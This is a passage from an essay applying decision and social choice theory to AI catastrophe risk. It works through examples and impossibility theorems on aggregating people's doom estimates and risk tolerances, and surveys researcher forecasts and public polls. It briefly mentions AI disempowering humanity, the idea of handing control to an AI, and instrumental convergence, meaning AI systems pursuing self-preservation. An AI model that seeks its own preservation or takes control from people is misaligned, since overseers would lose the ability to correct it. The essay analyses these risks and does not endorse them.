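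The conflict in the table also depends on the −2, which means the successionist would rather have no programme than an AI under lasting human control. Some successionists may think this, since the Vox article describes them as believing that it is wrong to hold back machines that could become our moral superiors. But successionists who gave human control a small positive value would support the programme whatever their estimate. They and the humanist would then still agree if both thought replacement unlikely.

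A milder conflict over values concerns what Teslo calls handoverism, the view that humanity should survive but let a benevolent AI direct its future. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Somebody who regards permanent loss of control as a catastrophe in itself would count a handover towards their doom estimate. Two colleagues could therefore build the same system even though one expects a handover and is content with it, while the other opposes a handover but is confident that it won't happen.

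Outsiders can't easily tell how common this is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, but that is one observer's impression. Williams also argues that readers can reasonably infer from the writing of Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

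Not all opponents of handover share the humanist's optimism. Mowshowitz reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to retain control but thinks they will quickly lose it on the current path. Someone with those views has a good reason to oppose the programme, and their opposition would break the unanimity.

### A catastrophe that everyone dreads

Unlike two people in a duel, most people who disagree about AI risk dread the same catastrophe, as Nora and Felix do. Ana and Ben dread it too, and their numbers make the difficulty easier to see.

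| | Gain b | Loss L | Stakes b + L | Tolerance threshold | Doom estimate | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 98 | 100 | 2% | 1% | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 40% | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Each expects a gain of 1, so both accept. They also rank the outcomes in the same order, and both would accept if they agreed on any estimate below 2 per cent.

The government cannot run the programme for Ben and spare Ana. Gilboa and colleagues' 2014 paper gives nuclear power and war as examples of decisions that a country has to make for everybody at once, and regards averaging people's utilities and probabilities as a natural approach to them. Suppose the government does this by adding up the utilities in the table and giving the two doom estimates equal weight. The total gain is 7, the total loss is 103 and the total stakes are 110, so society's threshold is 7/110, or about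 6.4 per cent. Its probability of catastrophe is the average of 1 and 40 per cent, which is 20.5. Going ahead scores

7 − 0.205 × 110 = −15.55,

and the government refuses a programme that both of its citizens want.

Ana has ten times Ben's stakes, so society's threshold is close to hers. But Ben's estimate gets half the weight in society's probability, which is therefore twenty times as high as Ana's. The government thus combines most of Ana's caution about losses with much of Ben's pessimism about the facts, although neither of them has both. At 20.5 per cent the programme would be worth −18.5 to Ana and 2.95 to Ben, so the negative score comes entirely from what she would suffer if his view of the danger were partly right.

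The same procedure gives the opposite result for Nora and Felix. Their social threshold is still 16 per cent, but their estimates average 15.5 per cent, so the government goes ahead. At that probability, the programme is worth −2.1 to Nora, who would refuse it, and 2.225 to Felix, for a total of 0.125.

### The condition on stakes and beliefs

To see what separates the two pairs, let sᵢ be person i's stakes, tᵢ her tolerance threshold and pᵢ her doom estimate. Her gain bᵢ equals tᵢsᵢ, so going ahead is worth bᵢ − pᵢsᵢ = sᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ) to her.

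A society that adds utilities and uses the probability P values the programme at Σbᵢ − PΣsᵢ. It accepts when P is below T = Σbᵢ/Σsᵢ. If ωᵢ is person i's share of the total stakes, then

T = Σωᵢtᵢ,

so the social threshold is the average of people's thresholds, weighted by their stakes. The social probability is a different average, P = Σwᵢpᵢ, where the wᵢ are the weights that society gives to people's beliefs and add up to 1. Subtracting P from T, and then adding and subtracting Σωᵢpᵢ, gives

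T − P = Σωᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ) + Σ(ωᵢ − wᵢ)pᵢ.

The first sum is the stake-weighted average of how far people's doom estimates fall below their thresholds, and it is positive whenever everyone accepts. The second is the stake-weighted average of the doom estimates minus the pooled estimate P. It is negative when people with large stakes tend to have doom estimates below P. Society overturns a unanimous yes when the second sum is negative and larger in size than the first.

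For Ana and Ben, the first sum is about 0.018 and the second about −0.160. For Nora and Felix, they are 0.092 and −0.087. In both pairs the optimist has more at stake, but only Nora and Felix are far enough below their thresholds to offset the difference.

If everyone shares the same doom estimate, the second sum is zero, and the result agrees with Harsanyi's theorem. The sum is also zero if society gives equal weight to everyone's beliefs and everyone has the same stakes, however much their thresholds and estimates differ. More generally, with equal belief weights, the second sum is the covariance between people's stakes and their doom estimates, divided by the average stake. Disagreement about the danger can therefore overturn the vote only if people's doom estimates are correlated with how much they stand to gain or lose.

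Society's verdict on Ana and Ben therefore depends on how their utilities are compared, which their votes don't determine. The table assumes that Ana's stakes are ten times Ben's, but each of them has a separate utility scale. If society counted Ben's utilities ten times as heavily, their stakes would be equal, society's threshold would rise to 26 per cent, and it would accept the gamble. It switches to accepting when Ben's utilities count a little over six times as much as in the table. If a government scored everyone's catastrophe as 0 and everyone's success as 1, all citizens would have equal stakes. With equal belief weights, it would then never overturn a unanimous vote on a gamble of this kind.

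Rescaling doesn't change the result for the duel. The two men already have equal stakes, and separate aggregation still rejects their fight because they want opposite outcomes. The case against a spurious agreement is therefore more secure when people's values are opposed than when they all fear the same event.

Society could also make the second sum zero by weighting each person's beliefs in proportion to her stakes. The total would then be the sum of the values that people put on the programme, 1 + 1 = 2 for Ana and Ben, and no unanimous vote could fail. But Ana's estimate would count ten times as much as Ben's merely because she has more to lose. Having more to lose gives her a strong reason to find out how dangerous the programme is, but it does not show that she has done so.

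It is unclear whether people with higher doom estimates tend to have larger or smaller stakes. Concern for future generations raises a person's stakes, and many of the people most worried about extinction share that concern. If they dominate, large stakes go with high doom estimates, and separate aggregation will not block a programme that everyone accepts but will have a different and more alarming effect.

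### A gamble that everyone refuses

Consider another pair, Carol and Dan.

| | Gain b | Loss L | Stakes b + L | Tolerance threshold | Doom estimate | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 2 | 98 | 100 | 2% | 3% | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Dan | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 500 − 600 = −100 |

Both refuse the programme. But a government that aggregates beliefs and values separately launches it, because the average doom estimate is 31.5 per cent, which is below the social threshold of 502/1,100, or about 45.6 per cent. Going ahead scores 502 − (0.315 × 1,100) = 502 − 346.5 = 155.5.

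This is a serious objection to separate aggregation. The government would be accepting what it regards as a 31.5 per cent chance of catastrophe for a programme that no citizen wants. Almost all of the benefit would go to Dan, who thinks the programme is a terrible idea. Exposing Carol and Dan to a risk of death that both have turned down is harder to justify than denying Ana and Ben something they both want.

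But Carol and Dan's refusal is as spurious as Ana and Ben's acceptance. Carol thinks the programme is fairly safe but can tolerate almost no risk, while Dan can tolerate a great deal of risk but thinks catastrophe more likely than not. If Carol's estimate were right, the government would be giving up a programme worth 470 to Dan to spare Carol a loss of 1. On Mongin's account, a spurious agreement doesn't commit an observer to either choice. Somebody who sets aside Ana and Ben's agreement because it rests on incompatible estimates can't treat Carol and Dan's as decisive just because it favours caution.

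Keeping the Pareto principle for refusals alone would also be hard, because it applies to any two options, regardless of which is the gamble and which is the safe choice. With AI, it may not be obvious which is which, since refusing is not safe either.

The reply removes an objection to launching the programme but doesn't give a reason to launch. That reason has to come from the averages, which depend on two contestable choices. Society would refuse to launch if Dan's estimate deserved more than about three quarters of the weight. It would also refuse if it put Carol and Dan on equal stakes, because the pooled estimate of 31.5 per cent would then exceed the threshold of 26 per cent.

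One could still reasonably hold that a government needs people's consent to expose them to a risk of death, but not to leave them alone. That principle is about consent rather than unanimity, because it would protect Carol just as well if Dan were eager to go ahead.

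## Telling a low doom estimate from a high tolerance of risk

The government that overruled Ana and Ben knew their doom estimates and what each stood to gain and lose. A real government would start with two yes votes, and from each it could infer only that the voter's doom estimate, p, was below the highest risk the voter would accept, t.

Ana and Ben both vote yes, although Ana thinks catastrophe very unlikely and would tolerate almost no risk, while Ben thinks it nearly as likely as not and would tolerate a great deal. Nobody could tell them apart from the votes alone. A no vote is just as ambiguous, since Carol votes no with an estimate of 3 per cent and Dan with an estimate of 60 per cent.

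Asking for more votes helps a little. Suppose the government could vary the size of the gain and find the smallest one that each person would accept. A person is indifferent when (1 − p)b = pL, or

b = L × p/(1 − p).

Each person's smallest acceptable gain is their loss from catastrophe multiplied by the odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p). For Ana this is 98 × 1/99, or about 0.99, and for Ben it is 5 × 2/3, or about 3.33. The government can infer only this product from the votes, and a small loss at high odds can give the same product as a large loss at low odds. It therefore needs to measure either the loss or the odds separately to work out the other.

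### Betting on extinction

Decision theorists often measure beliefs with bets. Suppose an observer offers Ben two tickets. The first pays £1,000 if the programme ends in catastrophe, and the second pays £1,000 if a wheel stops in its marked part. She enlarges the marked part until he doesn't care which ticket he gets. If £1,000 is worth the same to him with or without a catastrophe, the marked share of the wheel equals his doom estimate, whatever his tolerance of risk.

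With extinction the method breaks down, because a dead man has no use for £1,000. Let the money have a utility of 1 to Ben if there is no catastrophe and k if there is one, and let r be the marked share of the wheel. The first ticket is worth pk. The second can pay out in either state, so it is worth r(1 − p + pk). The two are equal when

r = pk/(1 − p + pk).

If k is 1, r equals p. But suppose k is 0.1, because Ben might be one of a few survivors who could still spend a little. If he puts the probability of catastrophe at 40 per cent, r is 0.04/0.64, or 6.25 per cent. An observer who ignored k would mistake this for Ben's estimate, though it is less than a sixth of the real one. If k is 0, Ben prefers even the thinnest slice of the wheel to the first ticket, just as he would if he thought catastrophe impossible.

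Utility is *state-dependent* when the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. Savage's theorem assumes that it doesn't. Describing outcomes more fully, so that "£1,000 and alive" and "£1,000 and dead" are different outcomes, would let each have a fixed value. But Savage's method also needs choices between acts that attach any outcome to any state, and no act can deliver "£1,000 and alive" in the state where the programme kills everyone. So nobody can offer Ben the choices that would settle his probability.

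### One voter, many descriptions

Once utility can depend on the state, a person's choices fit many pairs of probability and utility. Write U(s, x) for the utility of outcome x in state s. The expected utility of an act a is then the sum, over all states, of P(s) × U(s, a(s)). Now take any other probabilities Q that rule out the same states as P does, and multiply every utility in state s by P(s)/Q(s). Each term becomes

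Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × U(s, a(s)) = P(s) × U(s, a(s)),

which is what it was before. Every act keeps its expected utility, so the person makes exactly the same choices.

Ben's original numbers are a doom estimate of 40 per cent, a gain of 5 and a loss of 5. Halve the estimate to 20 per cent and double the loss to 10. The probability of no catastrophe has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, so his gain has to shrink to three quarters of its size, or 3.75. Going ahead is now worth

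0.8 × 3.75 − 0.2 × 10 = 3 − 2 = 1

to him, as it was before. The match isn't peculiar to this programme. Take a more cautious version with a gain of 4 and a loss of 1 on the original scale. It was worth 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and under the new description its gain is 3 and its loss is 2, so it is worth 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 again.

The same step can go much further. The last column below gives the programme's score when the government, as before, adds Ana's and Ben's utilities and averages their doom estimates.

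| Ben's doom estimate | Gain | Loss | Tolerance threshold | Government's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 5 | 50% | −15.55 |
| 20% | 3.75 | 10 | 27.3% | −6.19 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 20 | 14.3% | −1.45 |
| 1% | 3.03 | 200 | 1.5% | 2.00 |

Ben would vote the same way on every programme whichever row described him, because in all four his odds of catastrophe are two thirds of the highest odds he would accept. His votes reveal only that ratio. Yet in the first row he is a pessimist with a high tolerance of risk, and in the last he shares Ana's estimate and is slightly more cautious than she is. The government refuses the programme in the first three rows and accepts it in the last, where Ana and Ben agree about the danger and their unanimity is therefore not spurious.

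This is a more damaging version of Duffie's point about the oil bet. An observer of that bet could at least look for a reason, such as a job on a rig, why a dollar might be worth more in one state than the other. What things are worth certainly differs between extinction and survival, and only the size of the difference is uncertain.

### What would separate the two

The pollster can find out which row describes Ben by asking him how likely he thinks catastrophe is. If he sincerely answers 40 per cent, he belongs in the first row. She can also measure his threshold by asking him to suppose that the chance is exactly 10 per cent, whatever he really thinks, and say whether he would still go ahead, then repeating the question at other odds. He would switch from yes to no at 50 per cent if he belongs in the first row, and at 1.5 per cent if he belongs in the last.

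Both questions can mislead. People lose nothing by exaggerating the probability of extinction, and if extinction happens, nobody can pay the accurate forecasters. When a question stipulates the odds, people may not believe them. Someone who distrusts official assurances might hear "3 per cent", answer as though it were 20, and so look less tolerant of risk than she is. It would be sensible to ask both questions and also hold the vote. If someone puts the risk at 10 per cent, says she would accept at most 5 and votes yes anyway, either one of her answers is wrong or she does not maximise expected utility.

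Aaronson came close to supplying both numbers, but his Faust parameter was not the price of a particular AI programme.

### Estimates of the danger

Many AI researchers have stated a probability of AI catastrophe. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no time limit. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is about three times the median because some researchers gave very high estimates.

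Critics have asked whether so few answers can represent the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that the group assigned questions at random and that at least 95 per cent of respondents answered each of the two kinds of question that mentioned extinction. But random assignment can't correct for who agreed to take part. The group invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes one who refused, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He argued that the questions' framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many others stayed away for the same reason, the median is probably too high, though one refusal doesn't show that they did.

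A different audience can give a very different answer. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees put the same risk at 50.5 per cent on average. Some of the gap may be because the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, or because AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. But I think most of it is probably because people who go to an event about AI risk tend to be worried about it.

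Some of the spread in estimates comes from differences in what people count as catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 per cent, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. As with handover earlier, two people could therefore expect the same future but report different doom estimates because they value it differently.

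The Forecasting Research Institute avoided most of this problem in an adversarial collaboration it ran in April and May 2023 and reported in 2024. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which the world population stays below 1 million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Forecasters can apply that definition without deciding whether a future is good or bad.

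The two groups read, argued and revised their forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median forecast for 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030, and expected the answer to the best one to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, on average.

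The two groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and outcomes that included very low well-being and large falls in population. The sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the worried group 40, which is a third higher. On the narrower question, their estimates had differed by a factor of more than 160.

In more recent forecasts, the estimated risk depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Two experts could accept both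 numbers and still disagree about the overall risk. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an expert who gave rapid progress a 10 per cent chance would put the overall risk at 2.8 per cent, and one who gave it an 80 per cent chance would put it at 8.4 per cent.

Estimates often come with conditions that are easy to leave out. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A government choosing whether to regulate would also need Williams's estimate of the risk with regulation or a slowdown.

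A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that they may disagree about the facts partly because some are unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity may have made them less worried, or they may not have read about the danger because they found it implausible. The survey also found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But that answer depends on how much risk someone tolerates as well as how likely they think catastrophe is, so Ana could agree even if her estimate were 1 per cent.

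### Evidence about tolerance

There is far less evidence on how much risk people would accept. Jones's cutoffs of 35, 4.9 and 1.9 per cent, for coefficients of risk aversion of 1, 2 and 3, show how much values could matter, but he derived them from assumptions about consumption, not by asking people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also examines how large a risk a benevolent social planner would tolerate in return for faster growth, so it doesn't show what actual voters would tolerate either.

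Opinion polls survey actual voters, but usually without mentioning any odds. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the main result of a poll that the research centre AP-NORC published in October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that large majorities also want the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Someone who fears for her job could say that AI is moving too fast even if she thinks extinction is impossible.

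A preference for going slower is also hard to translate into p and t. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described in Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Anyone who favours slowing down is comparing two gambles, one of which brings the benefits later and presumably at lower risk. She may still think the fast version is better than not developing AI at all, in which case her p is below her t for both gambles.

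Sometimes a person gives an estimate and also says whether the risk is too high. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That suggests the highest risk he would accept is below 10 per cent, though he was not answering a question about a particular gamble.

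The head of an AI company can give a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe and keep building without having a high tolerance of risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned estimates of about 10 to 25 per cent and have kept building. This would show that they accept a risk that high only if stopping would remove the risk they were talking about. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if his company carries on and 21 per cent if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. He would carry on even if the most risk he would accept from AI as a whole were 1 per cent, and he might vote for all companies to stop at once.

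Experts sometimes borrow a threshold from another industry. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk. Even with practical safety measures over the next five years, the experts thought five of the categories more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe (University of Queensland, 2026). Neil Thompson of MIT said that nuclear power or aviation would treat such levels as intolerable. He is surely right about those industries, but their standards reflect what a power station or a flight is worth. The threshold t = b/(b + L) rises with the benefit b, so a technology with much larger benefits could justify a higher threshold for the same loss L. The study also counts financial and societal harms as catastrophes, so its percentages aren't estimates of the probability of extinction.

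### How much of the disagreement is about belief

Among people who have studied extinction risk closely, much of the disagreement is about the probability itself. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration answered a precisely defined factual question, and their medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Different tolerances of risk can't directly explain that gap, though they may have influenced which arguments each group found convincing.

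Whether such a gap would change anyone's vote depends on the threshold. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent is below all three of Jones's cutoffs. The worried group's 20 per cent is above the cutoffs for risk-aversion coefficients of 2 and 3, so in those cases the difference in belief would be enough to put the groups on opposite sides. With a coefficient of 1, the cutoff is 35 per cent, so both groups would accept, and any disagreement over policy would have to have another cause. The comparison is rough, because Jones models a single risk at the moment of adoption and the forecasters were looking ahead to 2100.

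Like Ana, some of the sceptics had low estimates but also little tolerance of risk, so they could easily side with the worried group on what to do despite the gap between their estimates. One remarked that even 1 per cent was a high risk. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying and a 25 per cent chance.

Beliefs about disaster explain less of the general public's attitude to AI than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70 per cent among superforecasters, 62 per cent among experts and 35 per cent among the public. Yet the public was the most pessimistic about AI overall. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the panel's previous round, 69.8 per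 cent of superforecasters and 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, against 42 per cent of the public. If fear of such events explained the public's pessimism, the public should have given the highest estimate of their probability. Perhaps the public expects smaller benefits, or cares more about harms such as lost jobs. The panel's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and an event that kills 50 people is far less severe than extinction.

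None of these results pairs a person's doom estimate with the highest risk that person would accept at stated odds, so we can't tell from them how many yes votes on a real programme would come from people like Ana and how many from people like Ben. A pollster could find out by asking everyone for an estimate, a threshold and a vote. The government still wouldn't know the size of each person's stakes, which it used to overrule Ana and Ben, because a threshold of 2 per cent is consistent with stakes of either 10 or 100.

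## What averaging beliefs and values separately requires

Economists have known since the 1970s that when people differ in both beliefs and values, a government generally cannot maximise expected utility using one probability of catastrophe and one scale of value for society without sometimes overruling a unanimous preference, unless society copies one of its members. This is true even if the government knows exactly what each citizen believes, gains and loses.

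### Two impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered a group that forms its probabilities from its members' probabilities alone, and its utilities from their utilities alone. The group then picks the option with the highest expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members shared, and never to pick one option when everyone preferred another. They proved that only a dictatorial way of forming the group's beliefs meets these requirements, meaning that one member's probabilities always become the group's.

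Dropping the separation, so that people's stakes can affect how much their beliefs count, would mostly not solve the problem. Mongin (1993) shows this in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 1995. He considers a single set of people with fixed beliefs and values, and an observer who ranks every possible act on their behalf. The observer must satisfy Savage's axioms and the ex ante Pareto principle, but may combine beliefs and values in any way.

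The result is simplest for two people, a case that Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, treats separately. Suppose their probabilities differ, and neither person's utilities are just a rescaled or reversed version of the other's. Under the weak Pareto principle, the observer's ranking must then be identical to that of one of the two people. Under the strong principle, no ranking will do. (A "dictator" in this sense needs no power over anybody. The word means only that society's ranking coincides with one person's.)

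### How two agreements contradict each other

Mongin explains that the proof applies the Pareto principle first to a genuine agreement and then to a spurious one. For example, Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and stands to gain 2 if it doesn't happen or lose 98 if it does. Ben puts the chance at 40 per cent and stands to gain or lose 5.

When a wheel determines the outcome and both people accept its odds, they differ only in their values, so any agreement between them is genuine. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that society's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, the good outcome is worth 7 to society, catastrophe −103, and leaving things as they are 0.

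Both people want the AI programme, so society must want it too. Society's probability of catastrophe, P, must therefore be below the 6.4 per cent threshold worked out earlier.

A different agreement pushes P the other way. A hypothetical rival programme, built on the opposite technical assumptions, would bring the good outcome in exactly the state in which the first programme would end in catastrophe, and would otherwise achieve nothing. The alternative is a technology with known odds: a 39 per cent chance of the good outcome, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 60 per cent chance of no change.

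| | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival programme | 0.02 | 2.00 | 7P |
| Technology with known odds | −0.20 | 1.90 | 1.70 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the rival programme. Ana thinks it will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it spares her a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. Ben thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of success. Society must therefore prefer it too, which requires 7P to exceed 1.70, so P must exceed 24.3 per cent. This contradicts the requirement that P be below 6.4 per cent.

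Society could reconcile these two agreements by counting Ben's utilities forty times as heavily, but then it would violate others. To see why no compromise works, let a and b be the weights on Ana's and Ben's utilities. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem, respecting every unanimous preference makes society's value for any act equal to a times Ana's value plus b times Ben's. Consider an act that produces some outcome x if the first programme would be catastrophic, and changes nothing otherwise. Write A(x) and B(x) for what x is worth to Ana and Ben. Society's own calculation gives P × [aA(x) + bB(x)], and this has to equal 0.01 × aA(x) + 0.40 × bB(x). So

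a(P − 0.01)A(x) + b(P − 0.40)B(x) = 0

for every outcome x. Putting in the good outcome and then the catastrophe gives

2a(P − 0.01) + 5b(P − 0.40) = 0

−98a(P − 0.01) − 5b(P − 0.40) = 0.

Adding the two lines leaves −96a(P − 0.01) = 0, so either Ana's weight is zero or society's probability equals hers. The second term must then also be zero, so either Ben's weight is zero or society's probability equals his. P can't be both 1 per cent and 40 per cent, so one of them gets no weight and society copies the other.

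The strong Pareto principle rules out even copying Ana's preferences. When Ana is indifferent and Ben has a clear preference, the principle requires society to side with Ben, but a society that copied Ana would be indifferent.

With three or more people, Mongin's result needs further conditions. If nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of other people's, society has to copy somebody's utilities. If nobody's utilities are a weighted combination of other people's, society has to copy somebody's probabilities. Where neither condition is met, a real compromise may exist. This could happen in a large country deciding among a few outcomes, because three outcomes allow at most two people to have independent utilities. But the weights would still have to satisfy an equation like the one above, which contains people's beliefs, so how much a citizen's welfare counted would depend partly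 on her opinion about AI.

### When an outcome's value depends on the state

Like Savage's theorem, these results assume that utility does not depend on the state, which is hard to justify when one of the states is extinction. Mongin finds that the impossibility disappears if utility may depend on the state. Society can then add up people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. Ranking options by this total respects every unanimous preference and satisfies the remaining axioms.

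He finds this unimpressive, with reason. Many different probabilities then fit society's choices, as they did Ben's, so the conflict between society's beliefs and its members' agreements disappears only because we can no longer tell what society believes.

Mongin then tries an intermediate theory that also uses people's preferences at stipulated odds, much as the pollster did when she measured Ben's threshold. This gives a definite probability for each person. Versions of the impossibility result hold again, but only for states in which people's values differ enough. With two people and the weak Pareto principle, for each state, either society's probability must equal one person's or everyone's utilities in that state must be the same up to scale.

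If the government only had to decide on the AI programme, the second description would fit, because the only possible outcomes in the dangerous state would be catastrophe and refusal, which Ana and Ben rank in the same order. The government could then respect their agreement without copying either of them. Problems arise once it also has to apply the same beliefs to rival programmes and technologies with known odds.

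### Which requirement to give up

Mongin reports that most writers on the subject respond by giving up the Pareto principle and keeping expected utility for society. They usually argue that rationality requires expected utility, and that nobody would want society to violate that requirement. He points out that this needs its own argument, since a standard for individuals does not automatically apply to society.

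In his paper on the experts, Mongin argues for holding the decision-maker to the standards the experts meet, and he also expresses a "highly qualified" preference for the majority's choice. His example is an insurer who consults a panel before launching a new policy. Because the insurer is a person like the experts, it seems natural to hold him to the same standards. A minister who has to decide alone about an AI programme is in much the same position. The argument is weaker for a parliament, which is not a person.

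The majority's choice also has a practical drawback, because the insurer can't aggregate beliefs and values separately without knowing both. If he doesn't know how to measure the experts' probabilities, he can only ask which policies they prefer, and those preferences are then all he has to respect. He also can't cleanly separate facts from values. Mongin observes that people dislike a hole in the ozone layer because of what scientists have told them about it, and that a fortune is worth much less to somebody who knows he will die tomorrow. Mongin concludes that the ex post approach has shaky foundations, though firmer ones than the ex ante principle.

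The other choice is to keep the Pareto principle and give up expected utility for society. The government could rank options by the total of people's own expected utilities. It would value the AI programme at 1 + 1 = 2 and the rival programme at 0.02 + 2 = 2.02, and it would never overrule Ana and Ben when they agree.

A government that values the first programme at 2 acts as though the probability of catastrophe were 4.5 per cent, since 7 − 0.045 × 110 is about 2. A value of 2.02 for the rival programme corresponds to a probability of 28.9 per cent. The government would act as though catastrophe were over six times as likely in the second decision as in the first, although both depend on the same fact. The difference arises because Ana has most of the stakes in the first decision and Ben has most of them in the second. Weighting beliefs by stakes therefore preserves any single agreement,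 but it requires a different belief for each decision.

### Letting society leave options unranked

Society could perhaps use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, as the two politicians weighing a reform did, and leave some options unranked. Suppose Ana considers every probability of catastrophe from 0.5 to 10 per cent, and Ben considers every one from 5 to 60. An earlier theorem by Eric Danan and colleagues implies that society can respect their unanimous preferences and give both of them weight, provided its range lies in the overlap, from 5 to 10 per cent. If their ranges didn't overlap, society would have to give at least one of them no weight.

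*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* examines people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each person has a function c that gives every probability distribution p a penalty. The penalty is zero for the distributions she finds most plausible and higher for the less plausible ones. She judges option f at least as good as option g if

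(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p)

for every p. A large penalty makes the inequality easy to satisfy, so an implausible distribution rarely prevents her from making a judgement. Preferences of this kind can be incomplete, and they can also be intransitive, so the theorem demands far less of society than Savage's axioms do.

Society still cannot respect everyone's preferences unless at least one probability distribution is most plausible to all of them. Suppose Ana and Ben both take every figure from 0.5 to 60 per cent seriously to some degree, but she finds 1 per cent most plausible and he finds 40. Although their views overlap almost completely, the Pareto principle forces society to give one of them zero weight. The same would happen if their most plausible figures were 1 and 1.1 per cent.

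The proof assumes that, for each person, some pair of outcomes matters to that person alone. For example, Ben is indifferent between refusal and a wheel that brings catastrophe half the time and success otherwise, but the wheel horrifies Ana. When the options differ only in such outcomes, Ben is indifferent, so society has to accept every judgement Ana makes. If society took some distribution more seriously than she does, it might fail to share one of her judgements. Society's penalty for each distribution p must therefore be at least Ana's penalty multiplied by her weight, and the same goes for Ben. Society has to give some distribution a penalty of zero, so everyone with positive weight must give that distribution a penalty of zero too.

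Relaxing society's rationality therefore helps less than one might hope. Weakening the Pareto principle has worked better, at least when people have plain ranges of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura drop the requirement that society respect spurious agreement to withhold judgement, and this gives them workable rules under which society keeps every combination of the probabilities that its members find plausible. It is not yet known whether some reasonable weakening would help when people find some probabilities more plausible than others.

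### The restricted Pareto condition

Gilboa and colleagues keep the assumption that society, like every individual, maximises expected utility, but they apply the Pareto principle only where beliefs cannot be the source of the agreement. They also assume that nobody is indifferent between all outcomes and that, as in the wine example, all probabilities are nonatomic and countably additive.

An event is *agreed* if every individual gives it the same probability. An act is a *lottery* if, for every set of outcomes, the event that the act leads to one of them is agreed. The technology with known odds is a lottery, and so is refusal, which leads to one outcome for certain. The AI programme is not a lottery, because Ana and Ben disagree about how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

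The *restricted Pareto condition* then requires that if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them too. Gilboa and colleagues proved that this condition holds if and only if

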